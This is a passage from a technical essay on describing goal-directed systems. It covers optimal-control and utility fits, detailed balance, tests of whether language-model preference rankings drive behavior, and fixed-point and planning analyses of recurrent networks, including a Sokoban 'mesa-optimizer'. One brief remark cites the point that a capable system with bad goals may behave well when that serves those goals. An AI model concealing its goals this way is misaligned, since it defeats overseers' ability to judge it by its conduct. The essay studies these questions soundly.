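D is zero if the system's beliefs about what caused the observation match those given by Bayes' rule, and positive otherwise, so F is never below the surprisal. A system can lower F by revising its beliefs, which reduces D, or by acting so that its observations are less surprising. According to the free energy principle, we can interpret self-organizing systems, especially living ones, as lowering F in these ways.

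A system spends most of its time in the states it keeps returning to, which make up its attractor, so those states have high probability and low surprisal. In the vocabulary of surprisal, they are the states the system "expects". If we add a little random noise to the spiral above, the surprisal of a state is proportional to x² + y², apart from an additive constant. The inward part of the motion lowers the surprisal, while the circular part leaves it unchanged.

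Critics charge that the principle is trivial. Anything that stays within a limited range of states must tend to return to its more probable states, or it would leave that range. If so, saying that it minimizes surprisal adds little to saying that it persists. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept much of this criticism. They agree that evolution also fits the description, though nobody should credit it with humanlike purposes, and they write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". In their sense, a system has goals only if it can model what would happen under different actions. Such a system can choose actions by the free energy it expects in the future, whereas simpler systems only reduce their current free energy.

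That distinction is sensible, but it comes from the condition about modeling consequences, which one could state without the principle. The charge of triviality is largely right, since the principle excludes very little as a hypothesis about an unspecified system. It is more useful as a method, because a modeler who specifies p and a set of beliefs gets predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

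The early versions also had trouble accounting for mistakes. Biehl and Virgo point out that these versions derived the system's model from its actual environment, so the model could never be wrong. But a mouse that has learned that cheese is always in the corner has a wrong model once someone moves the cheese. Later work, starting with a paper that Virgo and Biehl had previously written with Simon McGregor, allows the model to differ from the environment.

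### Changing what actions cost

If two descriptions agree on everything a system has done so far, we can change what its actions lead to and see which description still holds. For example, a robot on a track chooses its velocity u, and its distance from a target is x, so dx/dt = u. We observe that it always follows the rule u = −2x.

Suppose that the robot minimizes the total of e^(−ρt)(qx² + ru²) over time, where q is the cost of distance, r is the cost of effort and ρ is the discount rate. Let px² be the lowest total cost it can achieve from x. At every moment it should choose the u that minimizes

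qx² + ru² + 2pxu

which is the current cost plus the change in future costs. The best choice is u = −(p/r)x. At that choice the expression must equal ρpx², and if we write k for p/r, the gain of the rule, this gives

q/r = k² + ρk

Our robot has k = 2. A robot that doesn't discount the future (ρ = 0) and has q/r = 4 would behave in exactly the same way. So would one that does discount it, with ρ = 1 and q/r = 6, and one with k = 2 wired in and no cost function. We can't tell these robots apart by observing their behavior, however long we watch.

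Doubling r, the weight on effort, lowers the patient robot's ratio q/r to 2 and its gain to √2, or 1.41. The impatient robot's ratio falls to 3, and its gain, the positive solution of k² + k = 3, falls to 1.30. The wired robot's gain stays at 2. The table also shows two other changes.

| Robot | Gain at first | Effort costs twice as much | Each command gives half the speed | 0.1 time units before a deadline |
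| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wired to u = −2x | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patient (ρ = 0, q/r = 4) | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.39 |
| Impatient (ρ = 1, q/r = 6) | 2 | 1.30 | 1.65 | 0.56 |

Weakening the motor is a bad test because it doesn't change the patient robot's gain, so an experimenter who tried only this would mistake that robot for the wired one. Setting a deadline after which costs no longer count is a good test because a push just before the deadline has little time to reduce those costs. This test also distinguishes the two optimizers from each other. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves a related result for problems with a fixed end time. If the run is long enough and we fix the cost of effort, the way the system responds at each step uniquely determines the cost of the state.

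All three robots still reach the target after the penalty on effort doubles. "The target is an attractor" remains true of each of them, and that description is enough for someone who only cares where the robot ends up. The two descriptions differ on how fast the robots get there. After one unit of time, the wired robot has 14% of its distance left, the patient one 24% and the impatient one 27%.

Psychologists have used the same idea on animals for decades. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, then, away from the lever, made some of them ill after they ate it. Back at the lever, those rats pressed less. The researchers gave no food during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now had a bad result. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Adams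 (1982) found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing despite the illness. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second habitual. This narrower sense of "goal-directed" excludes habits. Practice can therefore turn an animal that fits the utility description into one that a fixed rule describes better.

A robot that has no way to learn the penalty on effort will fail the test whatever its goal. A system can also pass without calculating anything, if its designers have stored a table with the right gain for each penalty. The table and the calculation produce different behavior only at penalties the table doesn't cover. When the utility description works, it has a practical advantage because it predicts the gain at every penalty, including untested ones, from one ratio and one discount rate.

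The result can also depend on the time scale. A trained network with fixed weights normally receives no information about the reward that shaped it, so changing the reward program after training does not affect the maze mouse. If the designers resume training with the new reward, the weights change again. If training went well, a network that had learned a gain of 2 would drift toward 1.41. The training process then responds to the penalty on effort, while the network at each stage may just follow a fixed rule.

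### Systems that go around in circles

Cycles provide another test of the two descriptions. A cleaning robot, for example, might work in three rooms, A, B and C, arranged in a ring. Every minute it moves forward (A to B, B to C or C to A) with probability 0.6, moves backward with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays where it is.

In the long run it spends a third of its time in each room. It goes from A to B in 20% of all minutes but from B to A in only about 7%. Detailed balance would require these two figures to be equal, so there is a constant circulation among the rooms even in the steady state.

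A potential function V for this robot would have to fix the ratio of forward to backward moves. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, who measure such ratios in language models' outputs, write the condition as

log [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = βV(f) − βV(g)

where f and g are any two states and β sets the scale. For every forward move the left side is log 3, or about 1.10, so βV must drop by 1.10 from A to B, again from B to C, and again from C to A. The robot is then back in A, where βV would have to be 3.30 lower than it was. No function can do that.

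The general criterion is that the logarithms add up to zero around every closed loop, or equivalently that the product of the probabilities around each loop is the same in both directions. Here the products are 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.2³ = 0.008, so the criterion fails. When it holds, and every possible move is also possible in reverse, we can construct V by giving one state the value 0 and adding up the logarithms along any path from it to each other state. The criterion ensures that all paths to a given state produce the same value.

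The robot has no potential function over the rooms, but it does have a Lyapunov function if we take its state to be the three probabilities of finding it in each room. If it is known to start in A, these are 1, 0 and 0. A minute later they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and they keep approaching one third each. The Lyapunov function is their relative entropy with respect to that final distribution, which drops from 1.10 to 0.15 in the first minute and never rises. So a system can settle down in one state space while it circulates forever in another.

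No potential exists here for the same reason that no utility function fits the circular preferences of the candidate with the three contracts. In a common model of noisy choice, the log-odds of picking one option over another equal the difference between their utilities. If the candidate made each swap with odds of 3 to 1, utility would have to rise by 1.10 at every swap and still return to its starting value after three, which is impossible.

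The robot's circular movement doesn't show that its preferences are irrational, because moving from one room to another isn't necessarily a judgment that the second room is better. People go from home to work, then to the gym and back home every day, and nobody can pump money out of them because of it. As with the contracts, the circle disappears once we count each stage of the history as a separate outcome.

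We can do the same for the robot by counting its moves. Let n be the number of forward moves minus the number of backward moves, and let the utility of a history be n log 3. Each forward move then adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the utility. The rooms now form an endless line instead of a ring, so a full lap no longer ends where it began. This utility function is much more informative than one that rewards the robot for whatever it does, since a single number covers every history. Because the line has no end in either direction, the robot has no attractor in this state space.

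Failing the criterion thus rules out a potential over the three rooms but not a preference for laps. Passing it wouldn't prove much either, since a molecule jiggling in a fluid at equilibrium satisfies detailed balance and has no preferences. An experimenter could test whether the robot values laps by locking the door between C and A and opening a longer way around. A robot that only follows fixed probabilities will keep trying the locked door in 60% of its minutes in C, while one that values laps and knows about the detour will take the detour.

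## Whether language models' choices fit one utility function

Language models will answer thousands of questions about their preferences, which makes them much easier to survey than people or maze agents. Researchers have used the answers to support three claims of increasing strength: that a model's stated choices are orderly, that one utility function generates them, and that this function also drives what the model does when it isn't being asked about its preferences. The third claim can be false even if the first two are true, because a model might rank 500 outcomes without contradiction and still write the same essay whichever outcome depended on it.

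### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a language model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and required a one-letter answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

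To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a formula that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². Every time the question comes up, both utilities vary randomly around their averages, and the model picks whichever is higher at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

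where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins 84% of the time. A program adjusts all the averages and variances until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The fitted utility function has to predict the model's choices on pairs that weren't used to fit it. A function that only restated past choices, as in Shah's construction, couldn't do this. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the formula has only 1,000 adjustable numbers. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model more often picked the outcome with the higher average utility. This measure ignores the strength of preferences, so a 55% preference counts the same as a 99% preference.

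### Orderly answers

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. The fitted utilities predicted choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam used as the measure of scale. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were cyclic, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would make 25% of triples cyclic, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices across three pairs are cycles.

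Larger models also followed expected utility theory more closely. The utility their choices implied for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, was nearer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The same was true when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when the outcome depended on who won a future election. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

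Later tests mostly agree that models rank options consistently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models in each of four domains, such as animal species and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the worst of the 28 fits reached 0.889. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models follow the four axioms of expected utility and found that they complied more when they wrote out their reasoning first.

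There is strong evidence that capable models give consistent answers, but consistency alone doesn't show that the answers express preferences. A model asked which of two cities is larger will also answer fairly consistently, and Thurstone's formula would fit those answers well, with the model's estimate of each city's population in place of utility.

### One ranking or several

If every outcome has the same amount of noise, a single noisy ranking implies a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the model should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Picking A over C only 65% of the time would violate the condition, even though the three choices don't form a cycle.

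Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, checked this for seven open-weight models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. For nearly every model and task, violations were more common than a single ranking with equal noise could explain. They persisted when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. The typical excess, averaged over triples, ranged from almost nothing to about 9 percentage points across models and tasks.

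Failing the test doesn't strictly rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because they let the noise differ between outcomes. If A, B and C have average utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, with variances of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, then under Thurstone's formula A is chosen over B 54% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C only 73%. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single utility function.

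However, unequal noise can't produce a cycle of majorities, because the outcome with the higher average utility wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

They propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings. With probability π_k the model uses ranking k, and then

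P(i over j | k) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))

where θ_ik is item i's score in ranking k and α_k is the chance of answering at random. Rankings that are each consistent can produce a cycle when we pool them. If a model used A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often, it would pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three.

The mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings on the moral dilemmas was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B but 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B.

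That second figure is a problem for the proposal because Gemma 4 31B also violated the transitivity condition on those dilemmas, and several rankings can't explain violations in a model that has only one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across items, and that nobody has checked the inferred rankings against the models' reasoning or activations.

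Two of the tasks have correct answers, so several rankings from one model don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B was confused about a fact when it put Denver almost level with New York in two of its rankings and 41st out of 50 in its most common one. Some inconsistency on the moral dilemmas could have a similar source, but it's much harder to identify there.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a narrower domain where a formula for utility is easier to write down. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with an expected return of μ percent and a standard deviation of σ percent, and fitted

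V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a positive β means that the model dislikes risk. All twelve had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, take one portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. At β = 0.003 their utilities are 4.6 and 7.0, so the riskier one wins. At β = 0.011 they are 3.6 and −1, so the safer one does.

The models never preferred a portfolio that had both a lower return and a higher risk, and their scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1. They did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Buchanan and Foster tested by adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two on both return and risk. Adding it should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.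 A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

This score penalizes decisive models because it measures the change in odds instead of the change in utility. Adding one point to V (roughly one percentage point of return) raises Gemma's log-odds by 1.48 and Llama's by 0.04. If we convert the scores back to utility, the useless third portfolio shifts Gemma's comparison by about 1.8 points and Llama's by about 4, so the worst and best models swap ranks. By either measure, the utilities depend on the menu. As Buchanan and Foster note, this dependence changes the choice only when the two options are close.

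Wording can have larger effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to pick a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practicality. It reports an increase of 248% for buying a special treat instead of making a normal purchase, but only 36% for paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account. A utility theorist can reply that a treat and a routine purchase are different outcomes, and that people respond to such cues too. This is reasonable for the treat but less so for the gift card. Treating every change of wording as a new outcome would bring back Shah's problem.

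A good fit does not settle which theory of choice to use. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains choices in terms of beliefs, utilities and a number for how reliably the agent picks the best option, but notes that other theories, including prospect theory, would break down the same data differently.

### Judgments on a user's behalf

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a user and asked what that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that a traveler would pay at most $200 for room X and $260 for room Y, and the rooms are listed at $150 and $180. Y is the better deal by $30, so if we ask how much Y's price could rise before the traveler became indifferent between the rooms, the model should answer $30.

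For each of the six models, no set of dollar values could reproduce all the average answers. The best fit left an error of about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two ways of asking led to clear preferences for opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Ford and colleagues also compared each model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers for smaller steps between them. If the model's choices fit one utility function, the two should match, just as changes in a potential function sum to zero around a closed loop. The share of comparisons that did not match ranged from 6% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8.

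These results are a good reason not to build a shopping assistant that relies on a single round of such questions. They are weaker evidence about the models' own preferences, because a person with consistent tastes could still make inconsistent guesses about what a stranger likes.

### From stated choices to action

Mazeika and colleagues tried to connect utilities to behavior by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But a model that names a painting is still answering a question about preferences, so this result adds more to the evidence that models' answers are orderly than to the evidence that utilities drive their actions.

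Games require the model to act on its preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the last round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would get. The size of the error for the partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the model.

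Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test. They asked each of their seven models to write competition entries in the form of essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality from terminal illness. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which text was better without seeing the promise.

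If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the preferred outcome should have produced better writing. The table shows how often, excluding ties, the judges chose the text from the first condition in each comparison.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
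| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference for any model on any task. The effort instruction worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays helped.

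The models' writing also got worse when harmful outcomes depended on a promised payment, which weakens the objection that the models just didn't believe in the sponsor. It also shows that consequences in a prompt can affect a model's work. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that post-training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the worse writing may come from that training and not from the ranking of outcomes.

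Their result therefore counts against the claim that fitted utilities drive action in general, at least for the models tested, which didn't include the strongest available. The utilities may still matter for some actions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are much closer to stated choices than translation quality is.

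### Using abilities toward a given goal

A model can also pursue a goal that someone else supplies. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, put the goal in the prompt and asked how fully the model uses its abilities to reach it. Their score is

(R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random and R* is what the model could achieve with full use of its abilities. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

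In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Two random blocks average 15 cm in total, so a model that could reach 17 cm but reached only 16.5 cm would score (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

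Most of the eight models scored below 1, which would mean full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The tests date from March and April 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are a poor guide to current models.

This work concerns action, but it leaves open whether a utility function that fits a model's stated choices also drives its behavior. A high score would mean that the model works hard at an assigned task, which it could do with any ranking of outcomes, or with none.

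Arghal and colleagues point out that success becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with bad goals may behave well when that serves those goals. A score based on results has the same limitation.

### The missing comparison with dynamics

Nobody seems to have fitted a dynamical model to any of these sets of choices. Researchers have compared the utility models with other utility models, mixtures of rankings, and chance, so their success doesn't show that they predict better than a dynamical model would.

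Some of the experiments couldn't have revealed dynamics. Buchanan and Foster started a new session for every question, and Ford and colleagues kept earlier answers out of each prompt. This prevents one answer from contaminating the next but also removes the history that a dynamical model is supposed to explain.

A model's earlier answers affect its later ones in at least one setting. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), two models rated how they would feel if the price of a stock they owned rose or fell. When each rating came from a separate prompt, the ratings changed less with each further increase in the size of the price change. When the prompt included the model's earlier ratings, the relationship was closer to linear on average and varied much more between simulated participants. A fixed function from price changes to ratings can't describe both conditions,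 although these ratings are reported feelings and not choices.

The results of Tak and colleagues also loosely fit decision field theory. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B chose almost exactly by expected value, as the theory predicts for a chooser that deliberates for a long time. But reasoning could also have this effect by improving the model's arithmetic, without any gradual accumulation of preference. Varying the length of the reasoning, as decision field theory suggests, would help to distinguish these explanations.

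Another test is to ask a language model about the same pairs in several long conversations, in a different order each time. If its choices come from a fixed utility function with independent noise, their frequencies should be the same in every order. If impressions from earlier questions instead fade by 20% with each question, the previous question should keep 80% of its influence and one from ten questions ago about 11%.

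## Fixed points and planning inside trained networks

If earlier questions affect a system's later answers, the system must carry their influence forward internally. A recurrent neural network does this with its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and feeds into the next update. The network applies the same update rule at every step, so researchers can look for its attractors directly.

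### How to find a fixed point

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described the standard method. They write the network's rule as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the hidden state and F is its velocity, so F(x) = 0 at a fixed point. Running the network until it stops would find only stable fixed points, so they define half the squared speed,

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

which is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. The search has five steps:

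1. Run the network on its task and save some of the hidden states it passes through.
2. Starting from each saved state, adjust x to make q smaller, leaving the weights alone.
3. Keep the states where q reaches zero, or gets so low that the network hardly moves.
4. At each of these states, compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each component of the velocity changes when each component of the state changes. Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost like the linear system that this table defines.
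5. Compute the table's eigenvectors and eigenvalues, which give the directions in which small disturbances grow or shrink, and how fast.

Their first example has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The fixed points are (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). At the first two, both eigenvalues are −1, so small disturbances die out and the points are attractors. At (0, 0), the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so disturbances grow in one direction and shrink in the other, making the point a saddle. It lies on the border between the two attractors' basins, and a state that passes near it ends up at one attractor or the other depending on which side of the border it is on.

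Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three signs. Each of three inputs occasionally delivered a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse. Starting from 600 saved states, the method found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of signs, which arose in training without anyone designing them. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, and a strong enough pulse carried it across to a different memory.

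### Adding up the words of a review

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. They found about 500 approximate fixed points in each type of network, arranged along a line. Words like "amazing" push the state toward one end, words like "horrible" toward the other, and neutral words barely move it. If the input stops, the state quickly settles at a nearby point on the line and stays there. The whole line is the attractor, and the state's position along it records the evidence so far.

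The eigenvalues determine how long this record lasts. If each step multiplies a disturbance by λ, the disturbance decays with a time constant of 1/|ln λ| words. The time constant was about 1,000 words along the line and about 100 in the next two slowest directions. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so about 84% of the first word's effect along the line remains at the end, compared with 17% in the other two directions. The dynamics along the line are nearly the accumulation rule of decision field theory, with a fading rate s of 0.001.

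The line explains most of what these networks do, but a running total ignores word order, so it would get "not bad" wrong. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied an artificial version of the task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" only the next one. The trained network had the same line, plus directions for these two effects, along which activity faded faster. The linear approximation is off by about 10% after a single step, and the errors build up, so it classifies whole reviews much worse than the network does.

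According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N categories form a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. These networks relax toward an attractor without searching. They also don't pursue an outcome, since nothing they do changes the next word.

### One attractor for several tasks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on up to 15 tasks. In one task, the network sees a direction, remembers it and then points that way, while in another it points the opposite way. Remembering a direction requires a ring of fixed points, one for each angle.

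To find out whether two tasks use the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues blended the inputs that specify each task, (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂, and looked for fixed points as α rose from 0 to 1. The ring persisted and moved smoothly, so the network uses one ring for both tasks. For a less similar pair of tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped at a bifurcation, though they note that a different way of blending the inputs might still have connected the two. Silencing a cluster of units mainly harmed performance on the tasks that relied on that cluster's attractor.

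The shared ring is a reason for caution about equating goals with attractors. The network uses it both for a task that requires pointing toward the stimulus and for one that requires pointing away, so finding the ring would not show which task the network is doing.

Fixed-point analysis works well here because the inputs stay constant within each phase of a task, as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* points out. It is harder to apply to an agent whose surroundings change with every move.

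### A network that plans its moves

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues (2019) designed a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. It had no built-in program for simulating moves and learned by reinforcement learning, with 10 points for finishing, 1 for each box placed on a target and −0.1 for every step.

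Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. From the activations at a single square, the probes predicted which side the player would next step onto it from and which direction the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network and could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

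A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels, each with a short route that the network normally takes and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction pattern to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

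| Layer edited | Player's route | Box's route | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 56% | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% | 30% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 81% | 28% | 4% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them hold the plan. A high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will get pushed right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 58% fewer levels. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced the number solved by only 11%.

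The researchers could then work out from the weights how the network builds a plan. The weights copy activity from one square to the next in the direction that the channel represents, so routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls contribute negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. When the researchers made these values positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. This is the kind of mechanism that Kaplan and Craver say an explanation must describe. The researchers had worked out what the channels stood for before they analysed the weights, whereas Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers looked for goals in raw weights and failed to find them.

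The plan improves when the network has more time to compute before acting. Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers, and the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. Much of the benefit came from the network not pushing the first box too early.

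The network also gains time to plan by walking in circles before it touches a box. Six moves in a circle lose it 0.6 points, a small penalty compared with the 10 points it gets for finishing. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers retrained it with an option to wait that had a smaller penalty than walking, it waited instead of making many of the circles.

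### Search, relaxation or both

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. By search they meant generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They had found no sign that the network held several plans at once or assigned a value to each. The later study did find two routes active at the same time and the weights that select between them, but it remained unclear what determines which route is selected.

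Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a box that could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. When they preset the hidden state so that each route lacked only its last two squares, the network chose the longer one. When the long route lacked three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. So the network picks the route that connects first, or most strongly, whatever its length. In normal play every route starts from nothing and grows at about the same speed, so the network usually picks the shorter one.

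"It prefers short routes" predicts normal play but gets the first of these tests wrong. The board and the possible outcomes were the same in both tests, and only the hidden state differed. A simple model of two competing routes with strengths u and v shows how a head start can decide the matter:

du/dt = u(1 − u − 2v), dv/dt = v(1 − v − 2u)

The equations, which don't include route length, have attractors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a saddle at (⅓, ⅓). If both strengths start above zero, the route that starts stronger rises to 1 and the other falls to 0.

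The network may still be searching. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, explores all routes at the same speed and returns the first one that connects. It doesn't compare lengths either, and it would make the same mistake if someone tampered with its memory halfway through. The Sokoban network is probably best described as searching over routes by relaxation. It searches by growing and blocking routes, and the competition between them settles at an attractor. "Search over outcomes" is too strong, because the outcome, boxes on targets, is fixed, and the channels don't record how many points the network would lose by taking a route.

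Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that pursues its own objective through internal reasoning. The label is defensible if finding a workable route counts as the objective. But small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes make the plan worse, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

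Other results are only partly consistent with an attractor. When the 2024 team pushed the network into a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually went back to a better one, as a stable system would. When two plans were equally good, they could lock it into either. But if a good plan were a perfectly stable fixed point, waiting longer than 16 steps should do no harm. Someone could check whether it is a fixed point by holding the board constant and applying Sussillo and Barak's method to the hidden state.

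The dynamical description is also more useful than a utility function that rewards boxes on targets for understanding how the network fails on boards much larger than those it trained on. On these boards, the activity along a route fades before the two ends meet. Suppose, for illustration, that each square passes on 80% of the activity, so 11% is left after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 66% after ten squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activity grows without limit. In the real network, a factor of 1.2 did help with larger boards, but larger factors could leave the plan stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere changed chaotically.

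### Where the maze network differs

The maze network has no memory, so it carries no internal state from one move to the next that could settle to a fixed point. Each image of the maze passes once through the network's 15 convolutional layers.

Mini and colleagues tested the 11 cheese-tracking channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mostly through the cheese's position.

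The edits only partly controlled the mouse's route. After an edit to one activation, the mouse made each move along the direct path to the chosen square with an average probability of about 0.65 in 13×13 mazes. Editing all 11 channels raised this to about 0.70. At a steady 0.70 per move, the mouse would walk straight to a square ten moves away only about 3% of the time, though it could also get there less directly. The mouse was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

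These experiments show that the network uses the position of the cheese, but not how it turns that position into a route. It might search, or it might combine a few rules of thumb about walls and directions. The relaxation we can observe happens outside the network, as the mouse moves through the maze.

### What carries over to transformers

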